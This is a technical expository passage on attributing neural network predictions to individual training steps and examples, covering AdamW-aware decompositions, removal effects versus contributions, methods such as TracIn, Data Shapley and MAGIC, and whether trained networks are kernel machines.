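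In later steps, a single batch affects the scale less, but the effect lasts longer. Suppose a weight's squared gradient is usually 1, and the running average keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step. One batch with a gradient of 10 raises the average from 1 to 1.99, which cuts the weight's next update by 29 per cent if we ignore momentum. A split that treats the scales as fixed shows smaller contributions from the following batches but doesn't link the reduction to the unusual batch.

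In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fixed scales and other stored quantities to divide each step's effect on the validation loss among the training examples. Within a single run, their scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the changes that one-step Adam updates produced, compared with 0.84 for scores that assumed SGD. They also retrained models on many subsets of the data to estimate each example's value. The values estimated with Adam and with SGD had a correlation of only 0.06, although noise in the estimates may explain part of the disagreement.

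The mismatch also affects predictions about the end of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated how the final loss would change if one example were left out of one step, and checked the estimates by retraining. They followed each gradient through both of AdamW's running averages instead of treating the scale as fixed. For the language model GPT-2 at the smallest step size, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the retrained results, compared with 0.48 for a method that assumed SGD. For a small MNIST network with a step size of 0.001, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.08. Accounting for the optimiser improved the estimates in all twelve comparisons, but they were still unreliable when the steps were large.

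The scale must also come from the step at which the network used the example, which complicates some computational shortcuts. Random projection mixes the weights together, so the software must apply Adam's scale to each weight before it shortens the gradient (*dattri-LLM*, 2026). Many methods leave out the scale. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that the widely used method TracIn, which adds up products of gradients at saved checkpoints, omits it, while a later method, LESS, includes it and chooses better training data for models trained with Adam.

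### An exact decomposition for AdamW

ExPLAIND, the method of Eichin and colleagues, combines all these parts. It extends the exact decomposition of Bell and colleagues from plain gradient descent to AdamW and to SGD with momentum, including random batches and changing step sizes. As in that earlier work, averaging the query point's gradient along each step removes the linearisation error. For AdamW, the result is

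$$f_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\overline{\nabla f}_t(x)\cdot a_{ti}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\lambda\,\overline{\nabla f}_t(x)\cdot\theta_{t-1}.$$

The vector $a_{ti}$ is the part of update $t$ that comes from training example $i$:

$$a_{ti}=\eta_t\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{t}}\sum_{k\le t,\;i\in B_k}\beta_1^{t-k}\,\frac{g_{ik}\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{k-1}}(x_i)}{|B_k|\;\phi_t},$$

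where $\beta_1$ is AdamW's momentum setting and the division by $\phi_t$ is separate for each weight. An example's earlier gradients count towards the step at which they arrive. The scale $\phi_t$ keeps its actual value, and the proof does not trace it back to the data that produced it. The total is therefore exact, while the division among examples follows the fixed-scale convention.

The last sum, the regularisation term, contains the effect of weight decay. Unlike the three-term formula above, it combines the shrinking of the initial weights with the shrinking of earlier contributions. A large regularisation term can therefore mean that decay is removing something the network learned from the data.

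Eichin and colleagues checked the decomposition on three trained models. A ResNet-9 image classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using SGD with momentum. A small convolutional network learned MNIST digits and a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, both using AdamW. The table gives the share of each model's decisions that the sum of the contributions reproduced.

| Model | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
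|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.8% | 100% |
| Transformer, modular addition | 74.8% | 100% |

With 100 points, the output probabilities also matched almost perfectly. The theorem guarantees an exact total, so the experiment tests the numerical averaging rather than the interpretation of the terms.

### Scores by step, weight and example

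The decomposition gives a separate number for every combination of step, weight, training example and output. Summing these over examples and steps gives a score for each weight, and summing over weights and examples gives a score for each step. The same method works for any smooth function of the output, such as the loss, and for values inside the network. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so Eichin and colleagues also calculate an importance score, which adds up the absolute sizes of the effects on different predictions.

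ExPLAIND tested its scores for weights by ranking the weights of the MNIST network by importance and setting the lowest-ranked 70 to 99 per cent to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. Accuracy was similar to that of a well-known pruning method that retrains the network after each round of removals, and the outputs stayed closer to those of the original network, even though ExPLAIND used no retraining. This is good evidence that the scores identify weights the finished network relies on, because the test changed the network and measured the result.

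The scores for training examples did less well. Eichin and colleagues retrained the MNIST network on random subsets of the data, 1,000 at each of several sizes, and used the scores to predict how the outputs would change. ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and worse than a method called TRAK, except when the subsets left out only 0.1 per cent of the data, where it did best. On cats and dogs, none of the three was much use: the correlation with the retrained results was 0.06 for ExPLAIND and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. Eichin and colleagues note that their scores describe one run and were not designed to predict others.

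The full calculation takes a lot of computation. Applying ExPLAIND took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, while training and retraining the models took less than five hours on part of a slower one. Leaving out some training steps reduces the computation. In a longer MNIST run, the 60 per cent of steps that most changed the loss on held-out data were enough to reproduce nearly all the network's decisions.

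### The phases of a transformer that groks

Jeffares and colleagues studied grokking with a measure of complexity, whereas Eichin and colleagues used their scores to find which layers were changing the predictions and when. They trained a transformer on 4,000 addition problems, using all of them at every step. By about step 800 it answered nearly all of these problems correctly, but its accuracy on 2,000 test problems was still close to zero. Test accuracy then rose to 100 per cent at step 1,939, where training stopped. The weight decay was unusually strong, removing 0.4 per cent of each weight per step.

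The importance of the training data and that of the regularisation term grew together from about step 200, peaked near step 1,700 and then fell. In the final phase the regularisation term was the larger of the two. The layers followed a sequence:

- While the network memorised the training problems, the decoder, the final layer that produces the answer, had the most influence.
- The attention layer and the layers after it then peaked, followed by a second peak in the decoder. Eichin and colleagues interpret this as the middle layers forming a representation that works for new problems too.
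- The embedding, which turns the input numbers into vectors, became influential only after that. Its influence kept rising slightly to the end, while that of every other layer fell.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described grokking as memorisation, then the formation of a general mechanism, then a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Eichin and colleagues revise the last stage, arguing that the embedding and the decoder align with a representation that the middle layers have already built, which would explain the rapid rise in test accuracy.

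The scores for training examples show how the network represents numbers. After memorisation, a training problem's influence on a test problem began to rise and fall in a repeating pattern as the difference between their answers changed. The pattern first repeated about every two numbers, and later at longer intervals. Eichin and colleagues also measured how similar the test problems' scores were to each other. Near the end of training, a wave that repeats every 113 numbers described these similarities best, with a coefficient more than 13 times that of any other wave. This is consistent with the network treating the numbers as points on a circle.

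To test their account, they copied the attention layer and the first layer after it from the finished network into a new one whose other layers had random weights. The new network learned to solve test problems within 200 steps, without memorising first. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect, and layers copied from step 1,539 also worked, though final accuracy was slightly lower. They also put the finished network's embedding, decoder and last middle layer into partly trained networks, which raised accuracy by more than 15 per cent, while other combinations lowered it.

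These transplants are stronger evidence than the scores because they show that the middle layers contain something reusable before the outer layers can make full use of it. They do not show that weight decay caused the outer layers to adjust. That claim relies on the regularisation term, which also includes the removal of earlier contributions. The timing is also slightly blurred, because the scores credit a gradient's effect to the steps when it changes the weights, rather than the step when it was computed. With this network's momentum of 0.98, the gradients behind an update are on average about 49 steps old, a short delay compared with phases that last hundreds of steps.

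### A language model seen through its checkpoints

Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training. Because they had neither the weights between checkpoints nor the original batches, they made one update at each checkpoint on a new batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages and decomposed the resulting change in loss on unseen text. The average change was −0.000605, and the scores reproduced it with an average error of about 0.00000004. This took around 15 minutes per checkpoint on one graphics processor.

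Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feedforward layers, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle parts of the network became more important. At around the same time, weight decay on the output embeddings went from lowering the loss to raising it.

The part of the update carried over by momentum changed sign from one checkpoint to the next. Eichin and colleagues connect this to the short-term bouncing that Cohen and colleagues reported. But the checkpoints are snapshots from a very long run, so we can't tell from them whether the sign alternates from step to step. For the same reason, the 37 decompositions do not add up to the model's final predictions. Each one describes what one more update would have done at that checkpoint.

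## A step's contribution compared with the effect of removing the step

If a prediction rose by 0.2 during step 500, it is tempting to conclude that it would have ended 0.2 lower without that step. But without step 500, step 501 would have started from different weights. Its errors, gradients and update would have been different too, and so would those of every later step. The contribution of a step describes the run that took place. The removal effect compares that run with another one:

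$$R_t(x)=f_{\theta_T}(x)-f_{\theta_T^{-t}}(x).$$

Here $\theta_T^{-t}$ stands for the final weights of a run that skips step $t$ but otherwise has the same initial weights, batches and step sizes.

### Two steps with the same removal effect

The two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ shows the difference. As before, it starts from $u=1$ and $v=0.5$ and takes two steps of size 0.1 on the example $x=1$, $y=2$. The prediction at $x=1$ goes from 0.5 to 0.69875 and then to 0.91594. Both steps use the same example, so skipping either one leaves one step from the same initial weights, which gives a prediction of 0.69875. The removal effect is therefore 0.21719 for each step, although their contributions differ. The table also gives the values for a network whose tangent kernel is fixed at its initial value of 1.25.

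| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum | Total change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 0.19875 | 0.21719 | 0.41594 | 0.41594 |
| Removal effect | 0.21719 | 0.21719 | 0.43437 | 0.41594 |
| Contribution, frozen kernel | 0.1875 | 0.16406 | 0.35156 | 0.35156 |
| Removal effect, frozen kernel | 0.16406 | 0.16406 | 0.32813 | 0.35156 |

An exact formula connects the two quantities. If $\Delta f_k^{-t}$ is the contribution that step $k$ would have made in the run without step $t$, then

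$$R_t(x)=\Delta f_t(x)+\sum_{k>t}\big(\Delta f_k(x)-\Delta f_k^{-t}(x)\big).$$

A step's removal effect is its own contribution plus the change it caused in the contributions of all later steps. With the kernel frozen, the first step leaves a smaller error for the second to correct, so the second contributes 0.16406 instead of the 0.1875 it would contribute without the first. The first step's removal effect is therefore smaller than its contribution. In the real network, the first step also makes the prediction more sensitive to the weights. The added sensitivity outweighs the smaller error, so the second step contributes 0.21719 instead of 0.19875, and the first step's removal effect is larger than its contribution.

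For the last step of any run, the sum is empty and the two quantities are equal.

### Why only the contributions must add up

Contributions add up to the total change because the intermediate predictions cancel. Nothing cancels when removal effects are added, because each one refers to a different alternative run. Their sum can be larger than the total change, as in the real two-weight network, or smaller, as in the frozen one. So the effect of removing a group of steps is generally not the sum of their separate effects. In the real network, removing both steps lowers the prediction by 0.41594, while the separate effects add up to 0.43437.

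In longer runs, a step's contribution can be very large compared with the effect of removing it. Suppose the kernel is constant, every step uses the full training set, and each step closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between prediction and label. After 100 steps, the contributions add up to 99.4 per cent of the initial gap, with 5 per cent coming from the first step. Skipping any one step leaves the final prediction only 0.03 per cent of the initial gap further from the label, because the other 99 steps still close almost all of that gap. The 100 removal effects add up to about 3 per cent of the initial gap.

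The two quantities can have opposite signs. In the earlier example with two similar inputs, A and B, the first step raised the prediction at B by 0.225, away from its label of 0. Later steps lowered it to 0.0385 by the end of step 50. Without the first step it would have been 0.0405, because the run would have had one fewer step to separate the two inputs. The first step therefore has a contribution of +0.225 and a removal effect of −0.002 (0.0385 − 0.0405).

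A step can have zero contribution and still have a nonzero removal effect. For example, an update might move the two-weight network from $u=1$, $v=0.5$ to $u=2$, $v=0.25$. The prediction stays at 0.5, so the update's contribution is zero. But a training step of size 0.1 on the usual example then takes the prediction to 1.12, compared with 0.70 without the update, so the update's removal effect is 0.42.

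### How the effect of a step passes through later steps

Calculating a removal effect exactly means training again. A first-order formula avoids this by following the difference between the two runs. Just after step $t$, the actual weights differ from those of the run that skipped it by $\Delta\theta_t$. At the next step, both runs use the same batch, but their gradients differ because their weights do. The difference between the gradients is approximately the loss Hessian times the difference between the weights. Each later step $k$ of plain SGD therefore multiplies the weight difference by $I-\eta_kH_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch loss just before the step. At the end of training, the gradient at the query point converts what remains of the weight difference into a difference in the prediction:

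$$R_t(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_T}(x)\cdot\Big[(I-\eta_TH_T)\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\Delta\theta_t\Big].$$

Hara and colleagues introduced a formula of this kind for tracing training data in 2019, for the removal of one example from one step. The linearised contribution is $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t$, and comparing the two factor by factor shows where they part:

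| | Linearised contribution | First-order removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the query point | Just before the step | At the end of training |
| Later steps | Absent | One factor $I-\eta_kH_k$ for each |
| Weight update | $\Delta\theta_t$ | $\Delta\theta_t$ |

With the kernel frozen, the gradient at the query point never changes and the one later step multiplies the effect by $1-0.1\times1.25=0.875$. The first step contributes 0.1875, so its removal effect is 0.16406. In the real two-weight network, the formula gives 0.2230 for step 1 and 0.2290 for step 2, while the true value is 0.2172 for both. The step 2 estimate differs from that step's linearised contribution, 0.2054, only because it uses the gradient after the step instead of before it.

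The product determines which effects survive. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each later step multiplies the weight difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.05, less than 1 per cent of the difference remains after 100 steps. In a flat direction the difference persists, and where the curvature is negative it grows. At the edge of stability, $\eta\lambda$ is about 2 in the direction of highest curvature, so the factor is about −1. The difference in that direction changes sign at each step, and its final sign depends on whether the number of remaining steps is odd or even.

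The formula assumes that the two runs stay close together. Removing an early step can send training along a different path, where the Hessians from the actual run no longer give the correct curvature of the loss.

### Accounts of changes in the loss

Several methods divide up changes in the loss rather than changes in the prediction. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these, TracIn. In its ideal form, each step uses one training example, and that example gets credit for the whole fall in the query point's loss during the step. An example's score is the sum of its credits over the run, and the scores of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss.

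With larger batches there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples, so TracIn uses the first-order estimate. On an MNIST network with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues compared the estimates for whole steps with the actual changes in loss on 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. The practical version uses saved checkpoints, so its sum is approximate.

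Steps can rank differently when their contributions are measured on the loss instead of the prediction. In the two-weight network, the second step moves the prediction further, but the first reduces the loss more (0.2784 compared with 0.2590) because squared loss falls faster when the prediction is further from the label.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They replaced 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 with wrong ones, then ranked the training images by how much each had reduced its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two competing methods. The scores are therefore useful for cleaning data, but this test doesn't show whether they predict what happens when an example is left out of training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022)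 likewise distinguishes TracIn, which splits the loss change by training step, from the earlier methods in the survey, which define influence through changes to the training set.

Loss Change Allocation divides the change in training loss among weights instead of examples. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) multiplied each weight's movement by its entry in the gradient over the whole training set. They averaged the gradient along each step to keep the accumulated error below 1 per cent. In a typical step, just over half of the weights moved in a direction that lowered the loss. In ResNet-20, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the first and last layers each raised the loss over the whole run, while every other layer lowered it.

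By Lan and colleagues' accounting, the first and last layers had each raised the loss in total. They then froze the first layer at its random initial weights, so that it could no longer raise the loss. The network did not improve, because the other layers, especially the neighbouring ones, now lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer also made the other layers less helpful, but by less than the harm it prevented, so the training loss improved. These experiments remove a layer's updates rather than a training step, but in both cases the contribution differs from the effect of removal because the rest of training adapts.

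### Shapley values within a single step

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) combines an account with a small imagined change. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among participants by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. In the small network, each of the two steps gets the average of 0.19875 and 0.21719, which is 0.20797. These shares add up to the total change, but calculating them requires the runs with each step missing. For a real training set, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

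In-run Data Shapley avoids retraining by scoring examples separately at each step. It starts from the weights that training actually reached and estimates how the loss would have changed if only some of the batch had produced the update. The next step starts from the actual weights again, so the effect of leaving examples out doesn't carry over to later steps. The scores add up to the total change in loss, and the paper describes the method as a "contribution accountant". To first order, an example's score is identical to TracIn's. The second-order version adds a term for interactions within the batch, which lowers an example's score if the batch contains similar examples.

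For GPT-2, the first-order estimate of the loss change in one step was usually within 10 per cent of the true value, and the second-order estimate within 4 per cent. These averages leave out the most extreme 20 per cent of cases. Computing the first-order scores during training added hardly any time. The high correlation that Ding and colleagues found for their Adam version is also for one-step updates, so it is not evidence about the effect of removing a step.

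The closest thing to a removal test was a filtering experiment. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, then removed the texts with negative second-order scores, about 16 per cent of the total, and trained again. The new run reached the same test loss in around 25 per cent fewer steps. Contributions can therefore help identify a large group of texts whose removal speeds up training. The experiment did not check whether the size of any text's score matched the effect of removing that text.

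### Predicting the result of retraining

An older approach, the influence function, estimates removal effects from the gradients and the Hessian at the final weights. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, and it gives two copies of an example the same score whenever they were used. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the propagation formula to estimate the effect of leaving one example out of one step. Its method, data value embedding, works backwards from the last step and stores a vector for each use of an example. The estimated effect is the inner product of this vector with the loss gradient at the query point, so query points can be chosen after training.

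To make this computation feasible, the method approximates each loss Hessian by a sum of products of the examples' gradients. An example's stored vector is then its gradient times the step size, minus a portion of the vectors of later examples with similar gradients. If later batches train the network to do the same thing, little of the earlier example's effect remains.

The researchers checked the estimates for 100 MNIST images by retraining a small convolutional network, leaving out one image at a time and keeping the batch order unchanged. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.818 when they removed the image only from the last of ten epochs, and 0.682 when they removed it from all ten. The first test is easier because at most one epoch of further training follows the removal. In similar tests on another small network, the influence function's estimates had almost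 no correlation with the actual effects.

They also proved a bound on the error that does not grow with the number of steps if the step size and the curvature shrink in a prescribed way. Under the same assumptions, however, the effect of one example shrinks as the run gets longer while the bound stays the same, so the bound can be larger than the effect in long runs.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a method for larger models that avoids approximating the Hessians. The method gives every training example an adjustable weight, 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent, and calculates how fast the final loss at the query point changes as each weight changes. The calculation passes backwards through the entire training run, including the optimiser's stored averages. For plain SGD, the result is the propagation formula applied to the loss and summed over every step that used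 the example. The rate of change is exact, but the predicted effect of removing an example is approximate, because it is calculated as if the loss kept changing at that rate while the weight went from 1 to 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the target, predicting how removing data would have changed one particular model with the randomness of its training held fixed. They did this because repeating a run with new random weights or a new batch order changes the model's predictions even if the data stay the same, and no method can trace that variation to the data. With 1 per cent of the data removed at random, MAGIC's predictions for the image classifier ResNet-9 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained results, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions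 became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20 per cent.

The results for data value embedding and MAGIC, and those of Deng and colleagues in the previous section, can't be used to rank the three methods, because the tests differ in model, optimiser and amount of data removed. None of the tests removed a whole step, so they give only indirect evidence of the effect of removing one. MAGIC's high scores also depend on training that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training setups don't respond smoothly and must be modified first. One simple modification is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't assess the data used in those steps.

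MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query point, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by using each one for a weighted combination of query points and then reconstructing the separate effects. For the same number of passes, its two methods did better than the available alternatives on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. In robotics, *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how giving more or less weight to each recorded demonstration would change a robot's performance on its target task.

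### Opposite patterns late in training

The stage of training at which data matter most can depend on whether we measure contributions or removal effects. Measured with in-run Data Shapley, a text's average contribution to GPT-2's loss on a piece of mathematical writing shrank towards zero over the first 10,000 steps. Contributions to the loss are small once the loss has flattened out.

Data value embedding gave a different pattern for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. The estimated removal effects, divided by the step size, were very high at the start of training, dropped for a long stretch and then rose until the end. Wang, Song and colleagues explain this by the size of each gradient and how much later steps reduce its effect. The earliest gradients are so large that much of their effect survives. Those in the middle are smaller, and many later steps reduce their effect. The last examples lose less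 of their effect because few steps follow them.

The two sets of scores are on different scales, and both use formulas for SGD although the models were trained with AdamW. Nobody checked the language-model scores by retraining with single texts left out, but a related intervention supports the second pattern. The researchers trained Pythia-410M on batches chosen for their similarity to validation data, either throughout training or only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. Choosing batches only in those two periods achieved 96 per cent of the improvement from choosing them throughout, even though the batches between steps 2,000 and 20,000 were random.

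### When each question is the right one

Computing a step's contribution doesn't require deciding what would have happened without the step. Contributions are useful for finding when in a run a prediction changed, or which layers were changing it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the training set contains near-copies of an example, deleting one may have no effect even though the copies together were influential. Splitting the prediction into contributions credits each copy with the changes that occurred when training used it.

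The effect of removing a step, by contrast, is undefined until we specify what happens instead. Skipping the first step of the two-weight run lowers the final prediction by 0.21719. If the run without that step gets an extra step at the end, it finishes at the same 0.91594 and the removal effect is zero. Replacing the batch with a different one would give another value. With momentum, we must also specify whether skipping a step removes the whole update or only the new gradient, whose effects are spread over many steps. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, uses "counterfactual" only for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of data, not for a claim within a full causal model.

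Causal claims still need such a comparison. Someone deciding whether to delete a batch of suspect data wants to know how the retrained network would behave, and the contributions can get even the direction of the change wrong, as they did for input B. If the model is small, they can retrain it without the batch and measure the change directly. For a large model, they can use an estimate such as MAGIC's instead, preferably after a few retraining runs have confirmed that it works for that model and that amount of data.

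## Whether the sum makes a network a kernel machine or a boosted model

Under plain SGD, each step's contribution in the telescoping model is a sum over training examples. We can therefore regroup the terms by example, which gives each example one number for its total effect on a prediction. The regrouped sum resembles the formula for a kernel machine, an older type of model with a well-developed theory. The original sum over steps resembles gradient boosting, one of the most successful methods for tabular data.

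### What counts as a kernel machine

A kernel machine predicts by comparing the query point with every training example:

$$F(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and the coefficient $a_i$ sets how strongly, and in which direction, example $i$ affects the prediction. Bell and colleagues use a strict definition that requires the constant $b$ and the coefficients to be the same for every query point. It also requires the kernel to be symmetric, so that swapping its inputs doesn't change its value, and to equal the inner product of two feature vectors, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, for some function $\phi$. Traditionally, a person chooses the kernel before training, and training sets only the coefficients.

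The earlier example with two similar inputs, A and B, meets this definition. The kernel is 1.1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between A and B. All predictions start at 0, so $b=0$. After training, the coefficients are 2.75 for A and −2.25 for B. The prediction at A is $1.1\times2.75-0.9\times2.25=1$, which matches its label. The prediction at any other input can be calculated from the kernel and the same two coefficients.

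### Domingos's argument

Domingos set out to show that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately of this form, whatever its architecture. The argument starts by making the training steps infinitely small, so that the weights follow a smooth path and the linearised contributions become exact. Let $s$ be the training time, which is the step size multiplied by the number of steps so far.

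At each instant the prediction changes at a rate that is a sum over the training examples, because the chain rule splits the gradient of the loss as it does for a single step of SGD:

$$\frac{d f_s(x)}{ds}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i(s)\,K_s(x,x_i).$$

Here $g_i(s)$ is the loss gradient on example $i$ and $K_s$ is the tangent kernel at time $s$. Adding up the changes until training ends at time $\tau$ gives

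$$f_\tau(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^\tau g_i(s)\,K_s(x,x_i)\,ds.$$

This is not yet a kernel machine, because the loss gradient and the kernel are tangled together inside the integral. To separate them, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over the whole path:

$$K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)=\int_0^\tau K_s(x,x_i)\,ds,\qquad a_i(x)=-\frac1n\,\frac{\int_0^\tau g_i(s)K_s(x,x_i)\,ds}{\int_0^\tau K_s(x,x_i)\,ds}.$$

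The prediction is now $f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i(x)K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)$. Each coefficient $a_i(x)$ is the negative of the average of the example's loss gradients over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

The assumption of infinitely small steps is the easiest to relax. Domingos considered it a good approximation for typical step sizes, such as 0.001, and left larger steps as an open question. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) proves a version of the result for steps of ordinary size, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. The error is zero for linear regression, and averaging the query point's gradient along each step removes it for any network.

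The sum over examples at each instant is also sound. At a fixed moment, the loss gradients don't depend on the query point, and the tangent kernel is a valid kernel. Courtois and colleagues point out that the prediction's rate of change is therefore exactly a kernel machine, even though the prediction itself may not be.

### Coefficients that depend on the query point

The division is the weak point because the formula for $a_i$ includes the kernel between the query point and the training example, so the coefficient can differ from one query point to the next. The untrained network's output $f_0(x)$, which serves as the constant term, also varies with $x$. Domingos concedes both points in a remark after the proof but argues that the coefficients still play a role similar to the example weights in ordinary kernel machines.

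Suppose a network trains on one example for two units of time. The loss gradient is −1 in the first unit and −0.1 in the second, when the network has almost fitted the example. The table shows four query points whose tangent kernels with the example follow different paths during training.

| Query point | Kernel, first half | Kernel, second half | Path kernel | Change in prediction | Coefficient |
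|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| R | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| S | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | undefined |

The path kernel is the same for P and Q, but training moved P's prediction ten times as far as Q's because P resembled the example while the error was still large. No fixed coefficient can reproduce both changes. At R, the "average" loss gradient is larger than any loss gradient that occurred, because one of the weights in the average is negative. At S, the path kernel is zero, so computing the average would mean dividing by zero, even though the example moved the prediction by 0.9.

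If the coefficients may depend on the query point $x$, the form of the equation also places no restriction on the model. For any function $F$ and any kernel that is nonzero between $x$ and the first training example, setting $a_1(x)=(F(x)-b)/K(x,x_1)$ and every other coefficient to zero reproduces $F$ exactly. Domingos's formula is still informative, because the training run determines its coefficients. But results about kernel machines generally assume fixed coefficients, so writing a network in this form isn't enough to make them apply to it.

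Domingos also offers a version that moves the loss gradient into the kernel, which makes every coefficient the same. The new "kernel", $\int_0^\tau g_i(s)K_s(x,x_i)\,ds$, contains the loss gradient for $x_i$ but not for $x$, so it isn't symmetric: swapping the inputs changes its value. For losses whose gradient never changes sign, *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* proposed using the gradient's absolute value, but Bell and colleagues note that the result is still not symmetric.

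### Where the equivalence is exact

If the tangent kernel stays constant, it comes out of the integral, and the coefficient becomes the negative of the average loss gradient over time, which is the same for every query point. The coefficient is also the same for every query point if the kernel grows or shrinks by the same factor at all of them. This happens in the two-weight network with one training example, where the kernel with the training input 1 is $(u^2+v^2)x$, so the $x$ cancels in the division. The network's starting prediction, $0.5x$, still depends on the query point.

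In very wide networks the kernel stays almost constant, and weight decay can also remove the starting prediction. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* proves this for a network trained with weight decay on its last layer and a loss that penalises classifications without a sufficient margin. In the limit of infinite width, such a network evolves during training exactly as a support vector machine does. A support vector machine is a kernel machine that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, and its coefficients are nonzero only for the training examples that fall short of the margin.

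For networks of width $m$, the paper bounds the difference between the two by a multiple of $(\ln m)/\sqrt m$ when the decay strength is fixed. Going from 100 to 10,000 neurons per layer shrinks this bound to a fifth of its size. The literal claim that a network is a kernel machine is therefore true in the limit of infinite width, where the features the network uses to compare inputs do not change during training.

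### Whether networks discover representations

Domingos drew a more ambitious conclusion from the theorem, that deep learning relies on predefined features, as older methods rely on features that people choose in advance. In his view, deep learning's features are the gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent merely selects among them. Many researchers think instead that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data, such as hidden layers that respond to edges or word meanings.

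The architecture does fix in advance which gradients are possible. But which ones enter the path kernel depends on the weights that training visits, and those depend on the labels. A small network shows the effect. Let $f(x)=v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, with two inputs, one hidden neuron and no activation function. Its tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+v^2\,(x\cdot x').$$

Start from $w=(0,0)$ and $v=0.6$, and train with infinitely small steps on two examples, $(1,0)$ with label 0.8 and $(0,1)$ with label 0. The weights approach $w=(0.8,\,0)$ and $v=1$. The kernel changes from

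$$0.36\,x_1x_1'+0.36\,x_2x_2'\qquad\text{to}\qquad 1.64\,x_1x_1'+1.00\,x_2x_2'.$$

At the start, both inputs count equally towards similarity. By the end, the input that predicts the label counts 64 per cent more than the other. If we swap the two labels, the second input gains the larger weight, even though the architecture, training inputs and initial weights are the same. An ordinary kernel machine cannot adapt to the labels in this way because its kernel is chosen beforehand.

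The supposedly predefined features even include the learned hidden layer. Courtois and colleagues observe that if the last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to its weights is the output of the layer before it. The feature vector of the trained network's tangent kernel therefore contains the hidden representation that training produced. In Lin's network for modular addition, too, the kernel came to match waves in the sum of the two numbers only as training went on.

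Domingos's equation is compatible with learned representations because changes in the representation show up as changes in the kernel. Whether a particular network learns useful representations depends on how its kernel changes, which the general theorem does not specify. Bell and colleagues concluded from their own kernel values that most contributions to a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation.

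### Predictions far from the training data

Domingos also suggested that the equivalence explains why networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, as one would expect of kernel methods in high dimensions. That expectation comes from kernels whose values shrink with distance. The path kernel compares gradients, and Domingos points out that distant inputs can have similar gradients. In a small classification problem, Bell and colleagues found that their kernel's values rose with distance from the training data in most directions, and that a statistical model built on the kernel became more confident far from the data in those directions.

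Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation with a task that has a simple exact solution. The input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, where each 1 marks a crossing of a shape's border. The network must mark the positions inside the shape, which requires tracking whether the number of crossings so far is odd or even. The researchers designed a convolutional network that can do this exactly with suitable weights, and trained it on 10,000 rows.

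At width 8 or more, the network learned the exact solution. After training on rows with ten crossings, its error on rows with twenty was about $10^{-7}$. Narrower versions could in principle represent the solution, but they never learned it unless training started close to it. A slightly different architecture also failed to learn it. With extra layers, the network learned a good approximation, whose error grew from about 0.001 on rows with ten crossings to 0.01 on rows with twenty.

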